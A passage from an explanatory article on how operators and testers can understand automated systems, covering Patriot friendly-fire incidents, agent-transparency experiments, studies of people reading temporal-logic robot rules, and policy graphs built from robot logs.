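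Less has been published about Patriot's side. The Ministry of Defence's summary omits the classification criteria and the track values that met them, so outside readers cannot rerun the classification. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. Investigators could test this by running the planned descent through the criteria and noting when the missile label disappeared, but the summary does not mention such a test.

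The cause of the F/A-18 track is harder to settle. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the official summary never explains why the batteries misidentified the aircraft. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the 2003 incidents, and its task force was still hearing an "additional assessment" of this one 11 months later. In 2007 Hawley described an F/A-18 that Patriot had misclassified as a ballistic missile, but in his 2017 account the track was false and the aircraft was merely nearby. Tighter criteria could correct a misclassification, while false tracks require changes to how radars are placed or how the software combines their signals. A log of the reason for each label, as the higher grades of the draft standard IEEE P7001 require, would help to distinguish the two faults.

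### Three levels of transparency

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory studied the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of air defence training. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), the team's background report, sorts aids for operators by the question they answer. Aids that answer "What's the rule?" let the operator look up the rule that applies to the situation. The researchers considered such aids to be in their infancy for real-time use. Their best working example reviewed trainee F-16 pilots' simulated air combat, manoeuvre by manoeuvre, and could display the rule behind each criticism. The pilots had time to read the rules because they were in a classroom.

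Jessie Chen and other researchers at the same laboratory later developed a general model of what a display should show, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT. An "agent" here is software that makes or recommends decisions. The review *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reports that Chen's group treats transparency as the descriptive quality of an interface. SAT's three levels build on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The right-hand column below applies the three levels to the Tornado, with invented messages.

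| SAT level | What the operator learns | Possible message about the Tornado track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current goals, status and actions | Anti-radiation missile, heading for this battery. |
| 2 | The reasoning behind them | Speed and descent match. No Mode 4 reply. Mode 1 not checked: no codes loaded. |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and uncertainty | Label may change if the descent flattens. Friendly jets on approach can also match. |

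Patriot's symbol gave the crew roughly Level 1 information. A printout of the classification code would belong to Level 2, but most of it would be irrelevant to the track on the screen. The message in the table covers only the conditions that decided this case, including a check that the battery had been unable to make. Level 3 requires information from outside the rule, because the criteria do not show how many friendly aircraft will meet them.

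### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with people commanding a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one block with Level 1 information, one with Levels 1 and 2, and one with all three levels. In each block, the agent's advice was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

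Participants made better choices and trusted the agent more as the display showed more information. They did not take longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor the objective measures showed an increase in workload. This was encouraging because earlier studies had found that extra transparency required more time and effort from people.

Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues ran a 2016 experiment in which participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, another also saw the agent's reasons, and the last saw the reasons with further detail. Seeing the reasons made people better at rejecting bad suggestions. The further detail made the situation more ambiguous, and people who saw it accepted bad suggestions more often than those who saw the reasons alone. More information can therefore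 increase over-reliance if people can't tell what to do with it.

Cockpit designers now face the same problem. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) proposes a design concept for a display that a fighter pilot would use to manage several uncrewed aircraft. The pilot would have to keep track of an automated planner's proposals while flying a combat mission.

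Conditions in these experiments differed from those in the Patriot van. Mercado's participants could catch the agent's mistakes by comparing its reasoning with what they knew about the mission. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information to check the system against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic around them. The agent in the vehicle study also made enough mistakes for participants to learn to be wary. Patriot crews saw far fewer errors, and Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that the more reliable automation is, the more harm it does when it fails. According to FlightGlobal, the battery that shot down the Tornado had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

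### Would a better display have helped?

The three messages in the table total 35 words and cover one of as many as 50 tracks. At about four words a second, they take nearly nine seconds to read. Reading them would have taken almost all of the crew's time if they had less than 10 seconds, but would have left about 50 seconds to act if they had a minute.

Waiting was probably the best action, given the board's view that the software would have relabelled the aircraft. But if the aircraft had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew. To justify that risk, they would have needed to know how long they could safely hold fire. A display could show this as a countdown to the last useful launch time, which may help more than a full explanation of the label because it takes a second to read.

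The crew would also have had to doubt the label. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) record in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, complained of "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators. Vane also described the job as almost a full day of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". An operator in that position might take a list of matched criteria as further proof that the missile was real. The warning about friendly jets is the part most likely to prevent this, but a display can show only the uncertainty that its developers have put into it. The Army had test results on mislabelled aircraft and did not pass them on to its crews, so they probably would not have appeared on a screen.

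*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators would probably not have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information to overrule the software. This supports giving crews better information more than it supports relying on their judgement, though some of that information had to come from outside the van. The board thought a better view of the wider operation would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working IFF.

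A simpler display in the Tornado's cockpit might have worked better than any of these. Procedures existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the aircrew could use them only if they knew about the failure. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check with a control authority after take-off. A pilot warned early in a mission has far more than a minute to act.

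One line on a display at battalion headquarters could have been enough to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown: "Batteries in automatic: ready means fire." The officer would not have needed to understand how Patriot classifies missiles or to suspect that the track was false. The line takes about two seconds to read, and it belongs at Level 3 of the SAT model because it is a projection of what an order will do.

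### The changes the Army made

The Army dealt with the launcher problem by adding a feature called "Weapon Safe", which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, so crews no longer need to put launchers on standby to prevent an automatic shot. This should prevent a repeat of the misunderstood order, but it would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because according to the British account the Patriot crew chose to fire.

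Hawley and colleagues had set a stricter standard in 2006. They wanted every decision to shoot or hold fire to come from conscious reasoning rather than "uncritical acquiescence" to the software's recommendation. An operator who approved a launch because the target was marked with a missile symbol would satisfy Weapon Safe but not this standard.

The Army also increased oversight of engagement decisions and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. Trainees now learn how to query Patriot to confirm or reject a label, which is a modest version of the "What's the rule?" aid. Hawley thought, though, that Patriot's problems had more to do with how the whole chain of people and equipment worked together than with the design of any single piece of equipment.

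Later tests support that view. In 2006, Hawley observed a trial of software the Army had written partly to correct the faults of 2003, and friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017, Hawley wrote that these incidents continued to occur in tests of upgrades, especially when unexpected events put operators in situations their training had not covered.

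## Can people check a robot's rules by reading them?

Engineers could have compared Patriot's criteria with the landing procedures at Ali Al Salem before the war, and a tester who reads the patrol robot's four rules can find the intruder fault. Both checks depend on people being able to work out, given enough time, what a robot might do from its rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, a study at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. They showed 62 people short sets of rules for a robot playing capture the flag and asked whether a robot that obeyed them would always win. On average, 45% of people's answers were right.

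### Rules about time

The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for how measured quantities, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle, must behave over time. STL extends linear temporal logic (LTL), which handles only true-or-false statements and the order in which they hold. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define its two most useful operators roughly as follows, where p is any condition and a and b count from the present moment:

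- G[a,b](p), read "always": p holds at every moment from a to b.
- F[a,b](p), read "eventually": p holds at one or more moments from a to b.

The patrol robot's ranked rules pick one action in each situation. An STL formula sets conditions for a whole path, and a planning program can choose any path that meets them. Someone checking the formula therefore has to consider every path it permits, including ones a sensible person wouldn't take.

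### A capture-the-flag formula

Suppose a blue robot starts at column 0, row 0 of a grid. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Columns 0 and 1 are its home. The flag is at column 6, row 0, and a red robot stands still between them at column 3, row 0. Blue picks up the flag by reaching its square and wins by bringing it home within 30 steps. It loses if it runs out of time or comes within one square of red, counting diagonals. A designer gives the planner this formula, in which ∧ means "and":

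```
G[0,30](d > 1)  ∧  F[0,15](flag)  ∧  F[16,30](home)
```

Here d is the distance to red in squares, "flag" is true when blue is on the flag's square, and "home" is true when blue is in column 0 or 1. The "always" condition requires blue to stay out of red's reach throughout the game. Blue must also reach the flag by step 15 and be at home at some point from step 16 onwards. The flag visit comes before that return, so every path that satisfies the formula wins.

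At least one such path exists. Blue can go up two rows, across six columns and down two rows, which gets it to the flag at step 10. If it takes the same detour back, it is home at step 17. The rules are therefore valid, but changing a single number can make them invalid:

| Conditions for flag and home | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| F[0,15](flag) ∧ F[16,30](home) | Valid | Blue always returns after reaching the flag |
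| F[0,15](flag) ∧ F[0,30](home) | Invalid: blue can lose | Blue is already at home at step 0, so it can walk to the flag and stay there |
| F[0,8](flag) ∧ F[16,30](home) | Invalid: no possible plan | The shortest safe route to the flag takes 10 steps |

Participants in the experiment chose between these three answers. The "blue can lose" case is easy to miss because most readers will assume that a robot holding the flag then walks home. Five possible moves at each of 30 steps give about 10²¹ sequences, which is too many to try by hand, so a person has to reason about whole groups of them at once.

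### The experiment and its results

Siu and colleagues recruited volunteers from the general public and emailed research groups to find experts in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants studied the game and the notation, and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 items drawn at random from 60. Each item showed the starting position and a set of rules, written as a raw formula, as indented English with one condition per line, or as a decision tree. The researchers paid participants $5 for taking part and 67 cents for each correct answer, plus $25 for the best score.

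The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. Half of the 60 items were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time without reading anything would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the participants did. Participants didn't know the proportion, so they couldn't exploit it.

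Participants usually approved the rules, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, approving bad rules is more dangerous than rejecting good ones, which wastes time but doesn't put a faulty robot into service. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), in which students and researchers judged whether particular sequences of events satisfied LTL formulas. These people did much better overall, but there were signs that they too had more trouble spotting violations.

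Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations), so their confidence was almost useless as a warning of mistakes. People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who knew the subject best were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, so a commander would learn very little by asking one of them if they were sure.

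The format made no detectable difference to accuracy, even though participants preferred the English version, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Longer and more deeply nested formulas were not detectably harder either, though there was a slight trend towards more errors on the complex ones. The formulas ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols, which is too narrow a range to conclude that length doesn't matter. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph of text and much shorter than those in any real system.

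### How rarely researchers test the claim

Siu and colleagues also searched for papers published from 2012 to 2022 that mention both temporal logic and interpretability. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret rules written in temporal logic. Three cited social-science research in support, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. Siu thinks researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being understandable.

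Researchers outside temporal logic also rarely test claims of explainability with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7%. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the team had expected 30% or 40%. A keyword search will miss some studies, but probably not enough to explain that gap.

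A study can miss how hard a notation is to read if it excludes people who don't understand it. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) describes a survey on whether a layered form of LTL makes robot tasks easier to understand. The researchers recruited 25 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, then excluded those who scored poorly on the objective questions because they evidently didn't understand temporal logic. The remaining answers may show which notation competent readers prefer, but not how many people can read the notations.

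### Would training help?

The participants were new to this kind of task, which might explain their results. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance by having people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten sets of rules for a simpler game, in which blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps and stay more than one space away from red. The only possible answers were valid and invalid, so guessing would score 50%.

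One group only read the rules. The other two also had to draw plans on the grid that obeyed the rules, either three winning plans before calling the rules valid or one losing plan before calling them invalid. For one of these two groups, a program checked each plan and rejected any that broke the rules.

| | Reading only | Drawing plans | Drawing plans with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17 | 18 | 16 |
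| Gave up (left out of the analysis) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Correct answers (mean ± standard deviation) | 62% ± 13% | 66% ± 16% | 67% ± 16% |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |

The table leaves out four people who thought aloud as they worked. Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). Average accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the 2023 study, and most of the difference comes from having two possible answers instead of three. People scored 15 percentage points above guessing out of a possible 50, compared with 12 out of a possible 67 in the earlier study. The formulas were longer this time, at 43 to 97 symbols, but the game was simpler and the average excludes people who gave up.

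The drawings also show that some correct answers were lucky. In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the rules they were supposed to obey. When the rules were invalid, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn a plan that obeyed them than people who correctly rejected them. Someone could reject invalid rules because of a losing plan that the rules did not allow. Someone else could understand the rules well enough to draw three winning plans, but approve them because none of those plans included the possible loss.

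One participant described a better approach: "I imagined my robot was “suicidal” and was trying to get tagged." If that failed, the participant checked whether the robot could run out of time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for failures this way. They also suggest testing whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, do better than logicians.

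Longer training does seem to help with easier tasks. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested students on an embedded-systems course after they had been assigned a textbook reading, and again after a lecture. They also tested researchers at a symposium on a version of LTL for finite sequences. The questions differed between tests, and the second student test was harder, so the percentages are only roughly comparable:

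| Share of answers that were wrong | Students after reading | Students after a lecture | Symposium researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sequence satisfy the formula? | 27% | 20% | 8% |
| Describe the formula in English | 48% | 39% | 20% |
| Write a formula for this English sentence | 66% | 63% | 34% |

The researchers were good at judging a single sequence, but the capture-the-flag task requires reasoning about every sequence the rules permit, which is probably why experts in the 2023 study still struggled.

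Some of the same researchers have since built a free online tutor that tailors its questions to each learner's mistakes. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 254 users answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common misconception was to read an "always" into a formula that didn't contain one. These totals show which mistakes people make, but not whether the tutor helps them make fewer.

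### Puzzles and real robots

The experiment used a capture-the-flag puzzle with motionless opponents, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that their percentages would carry over to real robots. A soldier or engineer might do better because they would know the equipment, have some idea of how often its rules are wrong and face worse consequences for a mistake than losing 67 cents. But real opponents move and real rule sets are longer, which could make checking harder. Familiarity can also mislead people. In experiments from the 1990s that Siu and colleagues describe, computer scientists reading formal specifications about real-world things tended to use everyday reasoning about them instead of following the logic.

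People without training can do well when the question is narrower. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tests ASQ-IT, a tool for asking about a learned driving program's behaviour through temporal-logic queries. Participants with no background in logic were very accurate at choosing which of four English descriptions matched a query, and which of four queries matched a description. Their main errors were mixing up "behind" and "in front of" and ignoring constraints on the car's path. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn to read a short formula, though it doesn't show that they can foresee everything the formula allows.

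### Leaving the checking to a program

A computer can do the part of checking that people find hardest. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a simplified model of the system. The program either confirms that every run meets a specification or returns one that doesn't. For the faulty rules above, it could return the path on which blue reaches the flag and stays there.

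But someone first has to tell the program what counts as winning. That is easy in a game and much harder for a goal such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", an example from Hurley and colleagues. They cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out. In the Tornado shootdown, for example, the Patriot software apparently applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were too broad. A checker could have exposed the overlap only if someone had thought to require that the criteria never match a friendly jet on approach. The symposium researchers also made more mistakes in writing requirements as formulas than in any other task.

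Tools can help people notice when a formula doesn't match what they meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates example signals for a formula so that its writer can inspect and revise the formula. The researchers found the tool useful in their own work on dangerous driving scenarios, but that work was not a controlled test of the tool.

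Hurley and colleagues propose showing people the plans that only just satisfy the rules. STL can measure how far a plan is from breaking a formula. Under the rule d > 1, for example, a path whose closest approach to red is 2 squares has a margin of 1, and one whose closest approach is 5 squares has a margin of 4. A program could use these margins to select a varied set of low-margin plans for a person to look at. Selecting by margin alone might miss the robot that stays on the flag, since it can be far from red, so the set would need to vary both in where the robot ends up and in how close it comes to being caught.

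## Building a graph of a robot's behaviour from its logs

People who read a robot's rules often miss what the rules allow, and a neural network has no rules to read. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that instead records what a robot does, summarises the recording as a graph and uses the graph to answer a co-worker's questions in English. People can ask when the robot takes an action, what it does in a certain situation, and why it did not do what they expected.

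### From annotated code to an English sentence

The system works in six steps:

1. A programmer annotates the robot's code, marking which functions are actions (such as sending an alert) and which variables belong to the state (such as the battery charge).
2. The robot runs, and the system records the marked variables and actions.
3. The system turns the recording into a graph. Each point is a state the robot was in, and each arrow is an action that took it from one state to another.
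4. The system labels the states with predicates, which are yes-or-no tests that each come with an English phrase. The test "charge below 20%" might have the phrase "my battery is low".
5. When someone asks a question, the system finds the states that answer it.
6. The system looks for the shortest combination of predicates that fits those states and no other recorded ones, and puts the phrases into a sentence.

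The system does not examine how the controller calculates its choices, but it still depends on the robot's maker. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) point out in *ASQ-IT* that the annotations require access to the code. Later policy graphs need only a record of states and actions.

### Three questions for the patrol robot

Suppose the patrol robot runs its four ranked rules for a month and logs 10,000 moments. With three predicates, the log (invented here) reduces to this:

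| Obstacle near | Battery low | Person detected | Moments | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 9,400 | patrol |
| no | no | yes | 60 | alert |
| no | yes | no | 400 | charge |
| yes | no | no | 100 | stop |
| yes | no | yes | 20 | stop |
| yes | yes | no | 20 | stop |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | never seen |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | never seen |

An operator asks, "When do you send an alert?" Only the second row matches. The description "person detected" is too broad because it also fits 20 moments when the robot stopped. No single predicate fits the alerts and nothing else in the log, but the combination "person detected and no obstacle near" does. The system therefore outputs, "I send an alert when I detect a person and no obstacle is near."

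This sentence is false because the robot drives to its charger without calling anyone if its battery is low. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes the simplification step as giving a program one list of states to include and another to exclude. A state that never occurred is on neither list, so the shortest description can cover it by accident, as it does here with the case in which the robot lets an intruder go.

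Next the operator asks, "What do you do when you detect a person?" The log has 80 moments when the robot detected a person. It gave an alert in 60 of them and stopped in the other 20. The system can list both actions or only the most common one. Boggess and colleagues prefer the second option because the answer is shorter, but here it would leave out that the robot stops without giving an alert when someone is right in front of it.

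The operator then sees the robot halt silently in front of a worker and asks, "Why did you not send an alert?" *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) rebuilds Hayes and Shah's method to answer such questions. The program looks for similar states in which the robot usually takes the expected action, and reports which predicates differ from the current state. Here, the closest state in which the robot sends an alert differs only in having no obstacle nearby, so the answer is "because an obstacle is near".

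This type of question can also expose the intruder fault. If a person appears while the battery is low and the robot goes off to charge, the closest alert state differs only in battery level. A security guard with no programming knowledge would see from the answer, "because my battery is low", that the priorities are wrong, but only after the intruder has gone.

Asking in advance what the robot will do is less reliable. Climent and colleagues found that their logs did not cover every possible state, so their program answers questions about an unknown state using the nearest known one. For "battery low, person detected", two known states are equally near. The robot sends an alert in one and charges in the other, so the answer depends on how the program breaks ties.

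### What Hayes and Shah demonstrated

Hayes and Shah applied the system to controllers that used hand-written conditional logic, tabular reinforcement learning (which stores a score for each action in each state), and deep reinforcement learning (which replaces the table with a neural network). *Intention-aware policy graphs* gives a typical output, which explains that a robot delivering parts moves north because it is carrying the part and the delivery area is to its north.

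The neural network's task was CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. According to Climent and colleagues, Hayes and Shah compared the system's sentences with ones people had written, and allowed for the trained controller's occasional wrong actions.

Hayes and Shah describe the system as "facilitating fault diagnosis by non-experts". As Amitai and colleagues note, Hayes and Shah support this claim with example cases, not a user study. The examples show that the system can produce a sentence naming the condition behind a fault, but not whether a non-expert would think to ask the right question or notice a wrong answer.

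*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that the answers from a later system for robot teams describe likely paths, not one particular run. This is a further problem for an accident investigator, because a graph built from a month of logs can give the usual reason why the robot fails to call, but not necessarily the reason on the night of the accident.

### Choosing the predicates

The program's answers can include only conditions that someone wrote a predicate for. If the patrol robot stayed silent because its radio was dead, all three predicates would have the same values as in a successful alert, so the program would find no difference to report.

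Climent and colleagues found a way to detect such gaps, which is to let the graph drive. In each state, their program looked up the action that the network had taken most often and carried it out. They first used Hayes and Shah's ten CartPole predicates, and the pole fell or the cart left the track in a high percentage of runs. The predicates covered a pole that was falling, recovering or upright, but had no word for one that leans steadily while the cart moves along under it. The researchers added two predicates for this, "stuck left" and "stuck right", and tested the new graph on 105 trained networks:

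| What chose the actions | Runs that lasted the full 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Network | 78.65% |
| Graph with 12 predicates | 78.16% |
| Network or graph, picked at random each step | 72.95% |
| Network or a random action, picked at random each step | 5.54% |
| Random actions | 0.00% |

The third row is the most informative. Using the graph's actions half the time did little damage, while using random ones instead ruined the run, so the graph's actions fit well with the network's. Equal success rates alone would be weaker evidence, because two controllers can balance a pole equally well in different ways. The graph also failed more often than the network early in a run, probably because its coarse states make it worse at recovering a badly tilted pole.

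The missing predicates matter when people judge explanations by how sensible they sound. People could check whether the sentences from the ten-predicate graph made sense, but this did not tell them whether the sentences matched the network. Climent and colleagues concluded that human validation might not be enough.

Driving with the graph requires a simulator or a robot to spare. *Intention-aware policy graphs* also proposes a check that needs only the log. It measures how uncertain the action is in each state, using entropy:

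H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of moments in which the robot took action a. If the patrol robot's only predicate were "person detected", the 80 moments with a person would split into 75% alerts and 25% stops, which gives H = 0.81 bits. Adding "obstacle near" separates the two groups and brings H down to 0. High entropy can therefore point to a missing predicate, although it can also mean that the controller really does act at random.

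Each added predicate splits the log into smaller groups, so each probability is estimated from fewer moments. *Intention-aware policy graphs* notes that the critical states, where people most want an explanation, are often infrequent. A program can choose the predicates automatically by looking for thresholds at which the action changes, but those thresholds may mean nothing to a person.

### Surrogates for boats and cars

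In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) fitted a small decision tree, rather than a graph, to logs from uncrewed boats running software from the company SeeByte. The tree uses five features, such as the current objective and whether the boat has found an obstacle, to predict which of six behaviours is active. Another program turns the prediction into an English explanation.

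The tree was correct on about 90% of 5,056 logged instances from ten simulated missions. In a trial with two boats on the Charles River in Boston, it was correct on 99% of 1,331 instances. The trial was probably easier, because it did not include "hold position", one of the behaviours the tree had confused in simulation.

Gavriilidis and colleagues attribute the errors to internal variables that were probably missing from their log. In one example, a boat had already begun its survey, but the log's progress entry did not show this and the program gave a false explanation. An operator could not have told it from a correct one. The researchers evaluated the explanations only informally and left a proper user study for later.

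In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) built a graph from 830 urban driving scenes of about twenty seconds each. They described each moment with 11 hand-made predicates, such as the car's speed band and whether a pedestrian was ahead. They also listed possible goals, each pairing a situation with a suitable action. For example, "let a pedestrian cross" means braking or stopping when there is a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead.

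For each state, the program adds up the probabilities of all paths from that state that end with the car fulfilling a given goal. If the total is at least 0.5, the program attributes to the car the intention to fulfil that goal. Suppose the patrol robot has stopped in front of a person, and the logs show that in 60% of such cases the person steps back and the robot then sends an alert. That path alone gives the robot's intention to report the person a value of 0.6.

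Montese and colleagues could attribute at least one intention to the car 75.7% of the time, and the car then had a 92.0% chance of fulfilling it. Both figures come from the graph, not from predictions about new drives. Most scenes show the car simply driving along a lane. The intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk appeared only 1.0% of the time, and the car fulfilled it in 83.6% of cases.

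The graph helped the researchers find problems. In one scene, the intention to change lanes appeared after the change itself, and they traced this to a lane divider missing from the dataset's map. In the night scenes, the car never showed an intention either to stop for a stop sign or to ignore one. The cause could be the car's vision, bad labels or a lack of stop signs on the night routes, and the graph can't show which. These findings may reflect the data more than the driving policy. Montese and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on users.

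### When the number of situations explodes

A set of n yes-or-no predicates gives 2ⁿ possible situations. The patrol robot's three predicates give eight, ten would give 1,024, and twenty would give 1,048,576. A robot that logged one moment per second would need at least 12 days to record that many, and longer if situations repeated, as they do for the patrol robot, which spends 94% of its time in a single situation.

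Some of Montese and colleagues' predicates have more than two values, and multiplying the number of values for each predicate gives 122,880 combinations. The log has only about 33,000 moments, from 830 scenes of about 40 frames each. Many of the combinations are impossible, but the log must still be missing many of the possible ones.

Robots usually reach only a small part of this space. Boggess and colleagues studied a simulated search-and-rescue team of three robots, each described by six yes-or-no predicates. The 18 predicates allow 262,144 combinations, but the trained team reached only 63, linked by 577 transitions. The graph is therefore small enough to compute, though Boggess and colleagues considered graphs with hundreds of states and transitions too complex for people to understand. The graph also cannot distinguish combinations that are impossible from those that have not happened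 yet, so a combination missing from it is not necessarily safe.

Turning states into a short sentence also takes a lot of computation. When Boggess and colleagues adapted Hayes and Shah's method to teams, the program took 72 milliseconds to answer a "when" question for three robots but had not finished after an hour for four. To reduce the computation, they specify in advance which robots and predicates are relevant to each task. When explaining a rescue, for instance, the program ignores information about fires and obstacles. With this change, it took 31 milliseconds for the four robots and about four seconds for 19 robots in a warehouse.

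This filter depends on the user knowing which predicates are relevant. Someone who assumed that battery charge is unrelated to alerts would remove the one predicate that explains the patrol robot's fault.

Boggess and colleagues tested the filtered explanations on 116 people, who answered an average of 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with them and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. Most questions involved applying a given sentence to a map, and the unfiltered sentences often left out that a task needed two robots, so people using them lacked necessary information. The study shows that the filtered sentences are more useful, but not that readers could predict what the robots would do in situations the sentences did not cover.

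Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, made the search faster by accepting approximate descriptions. They report that the 2017 method took 60 to 120 seconds with ten predicates, and that the time grew exponentially. Their method selected from nearly 10,000 predicates within 50 seconds. They designed it for advice, such as telling people in a burning building that "the center hallway is on fire" when only parts of it are. This overstatement does no harm if it sends people to a safe exit, but a similar one in a description of when a robot sends alerts would be an error like the false sentence about the patrol robot.

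### Searching for clips with ASQ-IT

ASQ-IT shows people recordings instead of writing a summary. The user picks a start, an end and a constraint from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind a car, ends in lane 4", and the program searches a library of simulated drives for matching video clips. The menus allow 30,000 queries, and a search takes about a fifth of a second because the program only scans the log. The user has to work out the general pattern from the clips.

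The first ASQ-IT study showed that people with no background in logic can understand the queries. About 90% of the 38 participants were right on four of the six questions. A second study tested whether the tool helps people find a fault. The researchers built a simulated car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen, and then tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to identify the trigger, eight using ASQ-IT and five using HIGHLIGHTS, a program that chooses important clips automatically. An exact answer scored 3 points and a partly right one scored 1.

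| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 5 |
| Average score before checking their guesses with the tool | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Found the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |

The groups are too small to show that ASQ-IT is better. The scoring also exaggerates the change, because at first people could earn 2 points for a list of guesses that included the right one, but at the end they had to give a single answer. The way people worked is more convincing evidence. One ASQ-IT user suspected the right trigger, found clips in which it set off the fault, then searched for the same position in other lanes to see if the lane mattered. HIGHLIGHTS users could only wait for a useful clip to come up, and three of the five considered the correct answer and then rejected it.

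The test suited the tool in one respect, because the researchers built the trigger from predicates in its menus. A fault that depended on speed, which the menus lacked, would have been harder to find. Participants in the first study asked for speed and distance predicates.

ASQ-IT also finds only clips that are in its library. One participant set a difficult end point to see if the car would fail to reach it, and the experimenter had to explain that the program returns only clips in which the car reaches the end point. A search of the patrol robot's log for "battery low, person detected" would return nothing because the log contains no such moment. A tester who understood this could then run the battery down to 15%, step in front of the robot and see what it does.

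## Aircraft policies: a collision-avoidance table and air-combat networks

A log shows only the situations that a robot has met. For ACAS X, a family of systems that keep aircraft from colliding, engineers have a table that lists the response to every situation, but it has far more entries than anyone could read.

Large airliners worldwide carry an older system, TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Its policy is coded as a large collection of rules, but it still became hard to understand. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a 2010 MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, notes that TCAS contains "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". The rules also had gaps. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, against TCAS advice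 to climb. The other pilot was descending on TCAS advice, and the rules did not allow the reversal that would have saved them. Engineers later added a rule for this case. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos argue that a generally robust system needed a different design, which became ACAS X.

### Working backwards from a collision

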